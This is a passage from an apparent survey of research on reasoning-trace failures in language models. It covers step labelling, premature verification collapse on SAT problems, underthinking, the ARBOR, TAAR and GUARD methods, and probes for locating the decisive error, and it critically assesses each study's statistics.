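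| Lee, Agarwal and colleagues | 8 step types, 14 link types | Gemini models | F1 of 0.87 for steps and 0.65 for links, against people |
| Sourav and Balwani | 6 roles, plus 4 for unsatisfiable formulas | Text-matching rules | No figure published |

(F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and false ones.)

Labelling errors affect transitions more than counts of individual operations, because a transition needs two correct labels. If a labeller gets 86% of sentences right and its errors are independent, it gets both labels right in 74% of adjacent pairs. A single wrong label within a long run of verification sentences also creates two transitions that never happened.

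Coarser labels are more consistent. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), automatic methods agreed on over 85% of steps when the only choices were reflection, backtracking and "other", though methods can agree and still be wrong. Labelling may also be harder outside mathematics. On the olympiad traces, GPT-5 reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared a person's labels with a model's on 56 steps from agent tasks, and kappa was 0.43 for retrieval and 0.14 for reasoning.

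### Does the order predict the answer?

Li, Fan and colleagues fitted a regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models to see which features correlated with correct answers. Traces were more likely to end in a correct answer when exploration was followed by monitoring or a return to analysis, and less likely when it was followed directly by verification or the answer. A large share of exploration was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer. However, the regression didn't control for difficulty, and a model presumably explores more when a problem is hard for it, so the result doesn't show that less exploration would help.

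Lee, Queen and Zou separated problems by difficulty. They subtracted the share of reflective operators (qualifying, backtracking and hypothesizing) from the share of the other four. On problems that most models solved, this gap was 44.2 points in correct traces and 7.5 in incorrect ones. On problems that fewer than a third of the models solved, it was 30.4 points in correct traces and 34.9 in incorrect ones, which wasn't a significant difference. A rule such as "reflect less" would therefore have some support on easy problems but none on hard ones.

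They also trained a small classifier on the operator sequences. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem, it ranked the correct one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 60% for counting "wait" and 55% for trace length. Its accuracy was 66% when it was given only the first half of each trace. Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty, but the attempts come from different models. A related classifier, which also used the opening phrases, identified which of the 12 models wrote a trace 79.9% of the time. Some of the first classifier's accuracy may therefore come from recognising the stronger models.

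Training a model to write shorter traces can change the order too. Li, Fan and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with versions of it that other researchers had trained for brevity. In one of these, L1, the average trace fell from 9,897 to 2,437 tokens, the share of verification fell from 11.4% to 7.0%, and many of the loops between analysis and verification disappeared. Arora and Zanette's method shortened the average trace less, to 5,312 tokens, but kept the mix of episodes close to the original. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), which used a classifier trained on the same episode labels, also reports shorter traces with nearly the same mix.

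### Premature verification collapse

Sourav and Balwani tested five models on formulas of varying difficulty, using three prompts: a plain one, one that mentions an overseer, and one that stresses attentiveness. They focused on difficulty levels where a model was right 30% to 90% of the time, so that there were enough successes and failures to compare. For satisfiable formulas, an answer counted as correct only if the model gave an assignment that an external solver confirmed.

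They then matched wrong traces from one model with correct traces from another on the same satisfiable formula and prompt:

| Average (wrong / correct) | Llama3-8B wrong, Qwen3-14B correct | OLMo2-13B wrong, Qwen3-14B correct | Llama3-8B wrong, Llama3-70B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 40.1 / 60.0 | 26.8 / 60.0 | 41.9 / 32.5 |
| Share of verification | 61% / 49% | 74% / 49% | 61% / 64% |
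| Share of backtracking | 4% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 4% / 1% |
| Cycle rate | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| Transition entropy | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.60 |

Llama3-8B's wrong traces were shorter and less varied than Qwen's correct ones, with more checking and more cycling. They also began to finalize earlier, at 77.1% of the trace instead of 89.8%. They mentioned about as many of the formula's clauses, so the model hadn't simply ignored more of them. Sourav and Balwani call this pattern premature verification collapse, in which the model settles into repeated checking and commits to an answer before it has explored or revised enough.

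However, Llama and Qwen may write differently even when both are right. When the correct traces came from Llama3-70B instead, the wrong traces were longer than the correct ones and contained slightly less verification. The differences in repetition and variety almost disappeared, with cycle rates that were equal after rounding and entropies of 0.57 and 0.60. Sourav and Balwani still conclude that repetition and low variety are the robust part of the pattern, because both differences remained significant within the Llama family.

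Qwen's correct traces average exactly 60.00 sentences in both comparisons, which suggests that the analysis stopped counting at 60. If so, the other measures may describe only part of Qwen's traces. Shorter traces tend to have lower measured entropy because rare transitions have fewer chances to occur.

The supplement includes a stricter comparison of wrong and correct traces from the same model on the same formula and prompt. Wrong traces had lower cycle rates than correct ones in all three models tested, the opposite of the collapse pattern, though the differences were small and not significant in the two Llama models. Transition entropy was lower in wrong traces only for Llama3-8B. Premature verification collapse therefore seems to be mostly a difference between models, and it gives little reason to expect that breaking up cycles would make a given model more accurate.

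Two differences held in all three models. Wrong traces had slightly fewer sentences than correct ones, and backtracking was about two to three and a half times as common in them, but that is less than one extra backtracking sentence per trace. A model may backtrack because its attempt is already failing, in which case suppressing backtracking would not fix the attempt and might remove a chance to recover.

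### Early warnings

Intervening during generation requires a warning before the model answers. Sourav and Balwani recalculated their measures as each trace progressed and flagged it when a combined score crossed a threshold. They set the thresholds using each model's own correct traces on half of the problems, then tested them on the other half.

| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median lead |
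|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 sentences |

The high scores in the first two rows are hard to interpret because the study gives no false-alarm rates, and a detector that flagged every trace would score 100%. False alarms may have been common. Llama3-8B's traces averaged about 41 sentences, so a lead of 23 puts the typical flag in the first half. The score's AUROC rose above chance only near the end of the trace, so an early flag was probably about as likely on a correct trace as on a wrong one. Without the false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether acting on the flags would correct more answers than it breaks.

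### Searching for an assignment when none exists

To show that a formula is satisfiable, a model needs just one assignment that works. To show that it is unsatisfiable, the model has to rule out every assignment. Consider these four clauses:

(A or B), (A or not-B), (not-A or B), (not-A or not-B)

A proof can consider both values of A. If A is true, the third clause requires B to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. If A is false, the first two clauses conflict in the same way. A model that tries assignments instead might set both variables to true, find that the first three clauses hold, check the last one carelessly, and wrongly conclude that the formula is satisfiable.

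At the selected difficulty levels, Llama3-70B's accuracy was 52.6% on satisfiable formulas and 15.9% on unsatisfiable ones. In 80.0% of its completed answers on the unsatisfiable formulas, it wrongly claimed that a satisfying assignment existed. The two Qwen models solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas, so models of this kind can do the task. In the traces that wrongly ended in "satisfiable", the Llama and OLMo models searched less for contradictions and spent more time checking assignments. Proof by contradiction seems uncommon elsewhere too. In 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and argumentation, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found 161 instances of it and 2,514 places where a model chained one assumption after another.

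Sourav and Balwani interpret the errors as a mismatch between the procedure and the task. They removed answer-related features to check that they weren't just detecting the final answer in the text. The remaining features still separated wrong from correct traces, with AUROCs of 0.795 to 0.905. But when they used only the text before the answer and removed sentences that committed to one, the AUROCs fell to between 0.507 and 0.570. Most of the separation seems to depend on the end of the trace, where the model is stating or defending its answer. This weakens the evidence that the model followed a different procedure before reaching a wrong answer, and means these measures couldn't trigger a correction in time.

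The models may also simply lean towards answering "satisfiable". *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models and found that most kept giving this answer even for sets of formulas that were nearly all unsatisfiable. On the hard puzzles in *SATBench* (2025), GPT-4o-mini got 89.3% of the satisfiable ones right but only 13.2% of the unsatisfiable ones. The stronger o4-mini scored 91.1% and 65.0%. If a model leans this way from the start, the assignment checks in its trace could result from that leaning rather than cause its mistake.

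### The proof-search prompt

Researchers can strengthen or weaken single operations by steering a model's activations, but Sourav and Balwani changed the procedure with only a prompt. They took 52 unsatisfiable formulas that Llama3-70B had called satisfiable and reran each one with two different prompts. In the generic retry, they told the model that its previous answer might be wrong and asked it to think carefully and double-check. In the proof-search prompt, they told it to pick a variable, split into cases, follow the forced consequences in each case and look for a clause that couldn't be satisfied. The model could answer "satisfiable" only if it had a complete assignment and had checked it against every clause.

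The generic retry corrected 6 errors and the proof-search prompt corrected 44. The difference is 73.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 61.5 to 84.6), so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap also shows that the errors were not just unlucky samples that any second attempt would fix.

The accuracy figures are harder to follow. Sourav and Balwani report 13.3% originally, 10.0% after the generic retry and 85.0% after the proof-search prompt. These percentages fit 8, 6 and 51 correct answers out of 60 formulas, but they describe rerunning only the 52 errors. If they reran all 60, the generic retry lost all eight answers that had been right, and the proof-search prompt lost one.

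The cause of the improvement is less clear. The proof-search prompt was longer than the retry prompt, and it also hinted at the answer. It included a reminder that the model had previously answered that the formula was satisfiable, followed by the sentence "This formula may be UNSAT." The solver had labeled all 52 formulas unsatisfiable, so a model that ignored the six steps and just switched its answer would have scored 52 out of 52.

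Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a control on satisfiable formulas. The closest thing to evidence about procedure is that the share of sentences searching for contradictions rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, and the share committing to satisfiability fell from 2.6% to 1.1%. We would expect the first change from any model that follows the instruction superficially, and a different answer alone would produce the second. Sourav and Balwani checked only the final label on these formulas, so they don't know how many of the 44 traces contain a valid proof. Models can label a formula unsatisfiable without proving it. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) describes cases in which GPT-4 did so because the formula looked too complex.

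Shorter versions of the prompt could help separate the explanations. One could contain only the sentence "This formula may be UNSAT", and another could give the six steps without mentioning which answer is likely. If the hint alone corrected nearly as many errors as the full prompt, the effect would have little to do with the order of reasoning. A third version, of equal length, could give detailed instructions for a better assignment search.

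Zhang, Chen and Chen offer a good way to add the missing control. They pair each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differs by a single small edit, such as negating one variable, and give credit only when the model gets both right. A model that always answers "unsatisfiable" would have 50% accuracy but a paired score of zero. GPT-5 scored 0.79 on pairs with 25 variables, while models without special reasoning training typically scored below 0.2. If the proof-search prompt kept its 85% on the unsatisfiable formulas and got half of their satisfiable partners right, its paired score would be between 35% and 50%. If it got only a tenth of the partners right, its score would be at most 10%.

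The intervention might work without the solver's labels, because a program can check a proposed assignment clause by clause without knowing whether the formula is satisfiable. Every assignment for an unsatisfiable formula fails this check, so software could use a failure to trigger the proof-search prompt. However, an incorrect assignment for a satisfiable formula would also trigger the prompt, which would do harm in that case by biasing the model towards "unsatisfiable". Llama3-70B's 52.6% accuracy on satisfiable formulas suggests that this could happen often.

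## Locating the step where a solution goes wrong

A detector that looks for the word "alternatively" would flag both mistakes and corrections. Suppose the jacket trace has reached the new price of 100 euros, and the next sentence is "Alternatively, the two changes might cancel." The model has abandoned a correct line of reasoning one step before the answer. Now suppose the trace started from the assumption that the changes cancel, and the model then writes "Alternatively, take the cut from the new price." Here it has abandoned a line that could only have led to the wrong answer of 80 euros. To distinguish the two cases, the detector would have to account for what the earlier steps had established and whether the abandoned line could still have worked.

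### Underthinking

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for giving up a promising line of reasoning too early. They split traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 into "thoughts" at expressions such as "alternatively", using a language model to discard expressions that didn't mark a real change of approach. On average, wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors, so Wang and colleagues also checked whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to correct answers.

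The underthinking score is the share of a wrong response's tokens that come after its first correct thought. One wrong response ran to 7,681 tokens and 25 thoughts. Its first thought, 411 tokens long, contained the correct observation that the equations described ellipses, which could have led to the answer. The response's score is therefore 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946.

Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, which is probably an overestimate. The two language models that judged the thoughts had been shown the correct answer, and in a validation test they marked 18% of the wrong thoughts as correct. If such errors are independent, a response with seven wrong thoughts and no correct ones would still have about a 75% chance of being judged to contain one.

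Their remedy is a penalty that makes switch words less likely for a while after each new thought begins. The penalty applies whether or not the current thought is good, but *SmartSwitch* (2025) points out that switching does harm only when it is premature.

### Tracking the state of the solution

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, judge each step against what the model has established so far. They studied three tasks. ZebraLogic puzzles give clues about a row of houses and ask who lives in each one, what they drink and so on. The 24 Game asks for an expression that combines four numbers to make 24. PlanBench asks for a sequence of actions, such as stacking blocks in a certain order. The method, also called ARBOR, has three stages:

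1. A language model, the parser, assigns each step one of seven operations: derive a result, assume a hypothesis, verify, prune (reject), confirm an answer, restate, or comment without adding content. It also records the content in a fixed format, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact.
2. An ordinary program, the engine, uses these operations to build a tree. Each node contains a result and everything established on the way to it. An assumption opens a branch, and a rejection closes one.
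3. Task-specific checks, called oracles, determine whether a result follows from the state at its node, whether a correct solution is still reachable from there, and whether a committed answer is right. Fixed rules then label the failures.

The rules define eleven failure types in three groups. Repetition covers most of what other researchers call overthinking. Underthinking includes abandoning a branch that could still succeed and leaving a correct, finished solution to search elsewhere. Unsupported deduction covers steps that the established results don't justify.

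In one ZebraLogic trace, Qwen3-8B splits the puzzle into two cases at step 66. The table compares ARBOR's labels with those of detectors that use only the text, including a process reward model, which scores the correctness of individual steps.

| Step | What the model does | ARBOR's label | Text-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | Leaves Case 2, which can still succeed | Underthinking | Switch word flagged |
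| 87–88 | Derives the result of step 68 again in new words | Repetition | No repeated phrase; similarity points to step 53 instead |
| 90 | Contradicts the assumption behind Case 1 | Unsupported deduction | Process reward model misses it |
| 112 | Correctly rejects Case 1 | No failure | Process reward model flags it |
| 113 | Leaves Case 1 | Justified switch | Switch word flagged |

Another trace contains a more concrete mistake. The model assumes that Carol lives in house 4, which would put Bob in house 5. Clue 5 rules that out, so the model rejects the case. It then tries Carol in house 6 and puts Bob in house 5 again. It checks clue 13, which is satisfied, but never rechecks clue 5, and the trace ends with the error uncorrected. The step "Then Bob must be adjacent, so in house5" looks like an ordinary deduction, but it contradicts a fact the model wrote down four steps earlier.

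### How reliable the labels are

Four researchers in language processing reviewed steps that ARBOR or a text-based detector had flagged. A method's precision is the share of its flagged steps that the reviewers confirmed as failures. Its recall is the share of all confirmed failures that it flagged, which excludes failures that every method missed.

| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
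| Repetition | ARBOR | 64% | 37% |
| | Repeated phrases | 49% | 31% |
| | Similarity of nearby text | 62% | 45% |
| Underthinking | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| | Switch words | 27% | 62% |
| Leaving a correct solution | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| | Redundancy after the answer | 11% | 13% |
| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| | Low token confidence | 11% | 11% |

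ARBOR is far better at finding unsupported deductions, although the comparison disadvantages the process reward model, which was built for mathematics. For abandoned branches, ARBOR is barely more precise than switch words. The reviewers confirmed 14 of its 44 decided cases, compared with 12 of 44 for switch words. Li and colleagues explain that reviewers can rarely tell from the text whether an abandoned branch could still have succeeded. They gave the reviewers the oracle's verdict and the branch's history for 11 cases that couldn't be decided from the text. The reviewers then settled nine and agreed with the oracle on seven. This gives the explanation some support, but the sample is small and seeing the oracle's verdict may have influenced the reviewers.

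The parser is another source of error. It matched at least 89% of the reference labels on every task, but Li and colleagues had developed it on the same traces. They also tuned it to the Qwen3 family, so it would need new checks before being used on other models.

### What each failure costs

Li and colleagues measured the effect of each failure in 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B. The odds ratio compares the odds of a wrong answer in traces with and without the failure, adjusting for task and length. The last column gives the median share of the trace that the failure affects. For an abandoned branch, this share covers everything the model writes from leaving the branch until it returns, or until the end of the trace if it never returns.

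| Failure | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | Share of trace affected |
|---|---|---|
| Premature finalization (commits to an answer that is wrong or incomplete) | 10.12 | 4.9% |
| Infeasible derivation (derives a result its state doesn't permit) | 2.90 | 2.6% |
| False verdict (records the wrong outcome of a check) | 1.70 | 0.4% |
| Subgoal abandonment | 1.24 | 46.7% |
| Branch abandonment | 1.07 | 20.8% |
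| Re-derivation | 0.98 | 0.3% |
| False rejection (rejects a branch that could succeed) | 0.87 | 37.5% |
| Redundant re-verification | 0.37 | 0.3% |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 20% of comparable traces end in a wrong answer, the odds of a wrong answer are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 2.5, a probability of 71%, and multiplying them by 2.9 gives 0.725, a probability of 42%.

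The tenfold figure is also largely true by definition, because a premature finalization is a commitment to an answer that fails the oracle's test. The odds ratio falls to 2.1 when the count includes only commitments that the model made mid-trace and later revised.

Infeasible derivations are more informative. On the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on at least one infeasible derivation, compared with 1% of correct answers. The model's later checks caught fewer than a third of these errors on any task, and 40% to 59% were never checked. For instance, given 4, 6, 8 and 10, the model computes 6/(10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, which uses the 8 twice. Its check detects the unused 4 but misses the reused 8. A prompt to verify would therefore have to direct the model to the right constraint.

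Abandoning a viable branch barely changes the odds of a wrong answer, so the main harm is wasted tokens. Even the 20.8% figure probably overstates this waste, since the model may use those tokens to solve the problem another way. The model returned to the abandoned branch in 71% of cases on the 24 Game, 43% on ZebraLogic and 22% on PlanBench. After wrongly rejecting a branch, it returned much less often, in at most 21% of cases on any task.

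Repetition used surprisingly few tokens, with re-derivation and redundant re-verification each taking up about 1% of the total. Li and colleagues also looked at 441 traces that had run out of tokens on questions the model had finished in another attempt. They estimate that removing every repeated step would have let only 2% of these traces finish. This may be an underestimate, because ARBOR doesn't count restatements as repetition, but the reviewers often did.

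A better time to intervene may be after the model has found the answer. About 18% of failing traces contained a complete, correct solution, and on the 24 Game the figure was 31%. A program can check a 24 Game expression without knowing the solution, so it could stop those traces as soon as the correct solution appears.

### Penalties on switch words

Half of the steps with switch words abandoned a branch from which no correct solution was reachable (58% on ZebraLogic, 51% on PlanBench and 47% on the 24 Game). A blanket penalty on these words would therefore often keep the model on a branch that can't succeed. Li and colleagues say that the penalty would suppress justified backtracking as often as underthinking. But they labeled only 3.3% of the steps with switch words as abandoning a viable branch or subgoal, which suggests that it would suppress justified backtracking more often than underthinking.

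They propose applying the penalty only while the model has not reached a verdict on the current branch, but they haven't tested this. On the 24 Game, a classifier distinguished branch abandonments from comparable steps with an AUROC of 0.91, using the state of the tree before each step. Prediction was generally weaker on the other two tasks.

*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an abandoned thought was promising by making the model finish it. The researchers give the model only the question and that thought, block words such as "wait" and "however", and check whether it reaches the correct answer. If it does, they train the model to prefer this continuation to the original one, which switched to another thought. Across four models, average token use fell by 19% to 35% and accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points.

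These results make a selective approach look promising, but they don't show that the selection caused the gains. Every preferred continuation avoids the blocked words, so the training may also teach the model to switch less in general. Peng and colleagues' method also changes the model's weights in advance instead of intervening in a particular trace.

### Finding the decisive step by resampling

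ARBOR works only where a program can check intermediate states. Its oracles use the unique solution of a ZebraLogic puzzle, search the remaining arithmetic in the 24 Game, and run a planner on PlanBench. Mathematical proofs, open-ended questions and most work by AI agents have no equivalent oracle. Even on the puzzles, a program that can determine whether a branch can succeed can usually solve the problem itself, so the oracles are more useful for research and for labelling training data than for helping a deployed model.

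Resampling requires only a way to check the final answer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, use it to define the step at which a trace becomes unrecoverable. Let V(t) be the value just after step t (the chance that a rollout succeeds). The best value still to come is

V*(t) = max V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t

The decisive step, which they call the PIT step, is the first one at which V*(t) is 0.1 or less. Taking the maximum over later steps prevents a temporary drop from counting as the point of failure. Suppose eight rollouts from each point in a failed jacket trace give these results:

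| Step | 0 (question only) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 4/8 | 5/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 |
| V* | 5/8 | 5/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 0 |

The value falls to zero at step 2, but the trace recovers at step 3, so the decisive step is step 4.

Some failed traces have no decisive step. In a capability gap, V* is already at or below 0.1 before the model writes anything. In a near miss, it stays above 0.1 to the end, so another attempt from the last step could still succeed. Among Qwen3-8B's failures on hard mathematics problems, about 53% were capability gaps, 38% had a decisive step and 9% were near misses. The 53% figure may be too high. Subhnil and colleagues capped rollouts at 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000, so some problems may have looked unsolvable only because the rollouts were too short.

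### Can a probe find it?

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes on the hidden states could replace it. Their first probe, a small transformer, predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used only eleven features of the 8B model's text. But the probe often failed to recognise wrong answers. It rated 81% of the 8B traces with a decisive step, and 47% of the near misses, as at least 50% likely to be correct.

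Whether a probe scores traces with a decisive step above or below near misses depends on how it is trained. The first probe usually scored them higher (AUROC 0.76). A second probe, which read the same hidden states but was trained partly on rollout success rates, usually scored them lower (0.40). A low score is therefore a poor guide to whether a trace needs a fresh attempt or a correction at a particular step.

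Predicting that a solution will fail is easier than locating the step where it goes wrong. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the hidden state of the first step predicted whether the trace would succeed with an AUROC of 0.787, almost as well as a probe on the whole trace. The signal may reflect the difficulty of the problem, and because it is already this strong at the first step, it can't indicate which later step will fail.

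To locate the decisive step in Qwen3-4B's traces, Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on complete traces labelled with that step. They compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps and always guesses the same relative position, fairly late in the trace. The rule works quite well because the median decisive step came 70% of the way through the 4B traces and 75% through the 8B ones. Its guess was within two steps of the decisive step in 46.9% of cases, compared with 46.3% for the probe. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 points under one training scheme and no clear gain under another. On the 8B model, the one probe they tested did worse than the rule.

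The hidden states may still contain the information. The labels are noisy because they rest on few rollouts. The researchers also found that they had recorded the hidden states at slightly wrong positions. For about half of the traces, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) uses hidden states to look for a different step, the first one that is wrong in itself. That step may not be decisive, since the model can still correct it.

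A search using the stored rollouts located 80.4% of the decisive steps to within two steps, with results from only 6.6 points per trace. Those rollouts also defined the correct locations, so the search's score isn't comparable with the probe's. At four to eight rollouts per point, the search would take roughly 26 to 53 rollouts per failed trace, and scoring them would require the correct answer. *HPFA* (2026) narrows the search by sampling until the model solves the same problem, then looking for the cause where the failed and successful traces diverge. It discards problems the model always fails, so it can't be used on most capability gaps.

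### Thinking traps

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest wrong commitment that severely restricts the rest of the reasoning. They call it a thinking trap when later checks and new approaches don't undo it. In one geometry problem, the model assumes at segment 12 that the corners of a polygon lie on a circle, and all its later reasoning depends on that assumption.

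Chen and colleagues found traps in 89% of 484 failures on mathematics problems, ranging from 80% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The method probably inflates these figures, because the language model that labelled the traces had the correct answer and was told to identify exactly one trap, although it could report none. While preparing training data, the researchers also removed 406 of 4,680 traces that were labelled as never escaping the trap but ended in a correct answer. Either some of these labels were wrong or the traps were easier to escape than the definition implies.

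Traps tend to come early, with 44.4% in the first fifth of the trace, whereas Subhnil and colleagues' decisive steps usually come late. These findings are compatible because a model can make a bad assumption early and still have some chance of dropping it thousands of tokens later. On one subset, rollouts sampled after an early trap reached the right answer 16% to 20% of the time, so many of those traces would count as recoverable under a 10% threshold.

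If the early commitment does the damage, removing it should work better than asking the model to reconsider later. Chen and colleagues cut traces at three kinds of position and sampled new continuations. These are the shares that reached the correct answer:

| Model | Cut at the trap | Cut at a later attempt at repair | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
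| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Cutting at the trap worked best, but part of the advantage may come from starting almost afresh, since this cut removes more text than the later ones. Comparing it with a complete restart, or with equally early cuts that don't target the trap, could separate the effect of removing the trap from the effect of restarting.

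### Restarting before the trap

Chen and colleagues' method, Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart (TAAR), uses a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model to predict, from a complete or partial trace, where the trap is and the probability p that the trace will escape it. If p is at least 0.6, TAAR leaves the trace unchanged. Otherwise, TAAR deletes everything from the predicted trap onwards and has the original model continue. When p is 0.1 or less, it also makes the sampling more random or adds a request to rethink the problem from scratch. In the geometry problem, TAAR cut the trace just before the false assumption, and the model then found the correct answer.

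The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks. The first column averages four ordinary attempts. The second column shows the accuracy when a process reward model picked the best of the four.

| Model | Ordinary attempts | Best of four | TAAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% |
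| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6% | 80.3% | 79.2% |

Only the 8B model improved by much, and the largest model did slightly worse. TAAR also generated 31.2% more tokens than the ordinary attempts, so the comparison holds the number of attempts equal but not the number of tokens. For the 8B model, a gain of 4.6 points probably justifies the extra tokens. For the 4B model, choosing the best of four attempts gave most of the benefit without generating any extra reasoning.

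Deciding whether to restart mattered as much as deciding where. On four of the benchmarks, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 71.5% without intervention and 73.9% with TAAR. Restarting at every detected trap lowered its average to 69.1%, and across all four models this policy used 54.3% more tokens than ordinary attempts. Cutting the trace a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through gave GPT-OSS-20B 72.6% to 73.1%, so predicting the location added about one percentage point for this model.

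## Uncertain tokens as points of intervention

TAAR needs a second model, trained on labelled failures, to predict where a trace went wrong. The reasoning model's own next-token probabilities are much easier to obtain, because it already computes them during generation. If its mistakes tend to start where those probabilities are spread over many tokens, software could detect such points and intervene before the trace continues.

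### Entropy and forking tokens

Token entropy, written H(t) for position t, is the sum of −p log p over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. Most studies of entropy in reasoning traces use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). If the model gives "So" 40%, "Now" 30%, "Wait" 20% and "But" 10% at the start of a sentence, the entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats.

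*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch there. It set the entropy threshold at 0.672, which 80% of its sampled tokens fell below. Bigelow and colleagues had used the same term more strictly, for tokens whose replacement changed the distribution of final answers. High entropy shows only that the model could easily have written something else, so resampling is needed to find out whether the alternative would have led to a different answer.

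Methods that intervene at uncertain tokens usually rest on the stronger hypothesis that a few uncertain choices, often early ones, determine how the rest of a trace goes, and that the model then reasons coherently from those choices. If the jacket trace opens with the claim that the two changes cancel, every later sentence can follow from that claim and the answer will still be 80.

### Where failures begin

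In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's reasoning traces for competition mathematics problems. They split each trace into paragraphs and had Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, mark a paragraph invalid if it introduced an error that kept the model from reaching the correct answer. They call the transition from a valid paragraph to an invalid one a failure onset.

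Over 85% of the onsets came in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the failed traces contained just one invalid paragraph. The text after an onset was usually consistent with the error. Average entropy rose sharply in the paragraph where the error appeared, then fell back, though invalid paragraphs had higher entropy than valid ones overall.

The errors appear early partly because the study measures position as a fraction of the trace's length. Failed traces were much longer than correct ones, and most of the extra length came after the error. An error at token 1,500 is halfway through a trace of 3,000 tokens but only 15% of the way through a trace of 10,000.

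To see whether the failures were avoidable, the researchers sampled several new continuations from the last valid paragraph. In more than 20% of failed traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. They conclude that many failures come from a particular choice rather than missing knowledge. That is fair for these traces, but in the rest, no sampled continuation succeeded. Even a perfect detector of failure onsets would therefore leave many failures that redirecting the model might not fix.

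### GUARD

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues built a method called GUARD on these findings. It works as follows:

1. At each paragraph break, GUARD compares the entropy of the next token with all the earlier entropies in the trace. It intervenes if the new value is above their 90th percentile.
2. The model writes three continuations of 200 tokens. One continues normally, one starts with "Wait," and one starts with "Let me reconsider:".
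3. GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy and discards the other two.
4. Once less than 20% of the token budget remains, GUARD stops branching. If the model then tries to write "Wait", GUARD replaces it with the end-of-thinking marker.

The third step selects for confidence, so it can favor a wrong answer. On the jacket problem, it could choose a continuation that confidently states that the changes cancel over one that starts less confidently but applies the cut correctly.

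The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. The s1 method appends "Wait" to lengthen the model's reasoning.

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 36.2% (6,600) | 51.3% (6,000) | 61.8% (6,600) |
| s1 | 38.0% (7,200) | 53.3% (6,800) | 60.2% (7,300) |
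| Majority vote of four traces | 42.6% (24,400) | 53.4% (21,800) | 63.1% (21,800) |
| GUARD | 45.0% (7,300) | 59.8% (6,700) | 71.3% (7,500) |

The closest comparison at equal compute is with s1, which GUARD beat by 6.5 to 11.1 points. This may slightly overstate GUARD's advantage, since it isn't clear whether its token counts include the discarded continuations.

A bigger problem is that much of the gain seems to depend on the forced stop. Every trace had a limit of 10,000 tokens. The 7B model's ordinary traces on one competition benchmark averaged 8,400, so many probably hit the limit before giving an answer. When Zhu and colleagues removed the forced stop, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above ordinary generation. They don't report results for the forced stop without branching, so the contribution of the entropy trigger remains uncertain.

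The 59.8% is also the best result among the settings they tried on these same benchmarks, so the published gain is probably somewhat inflated. Changing the entropy threshold, the length of the continuations or the timing of the forced stop gave between 54.8% and 58.0%, which still beats ordinary generation. They report no version that branches at random paragraph breaks, which would show whether choosing moments by entropy works better than choosing them at random.

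### Borrowing tokens from a stronger model

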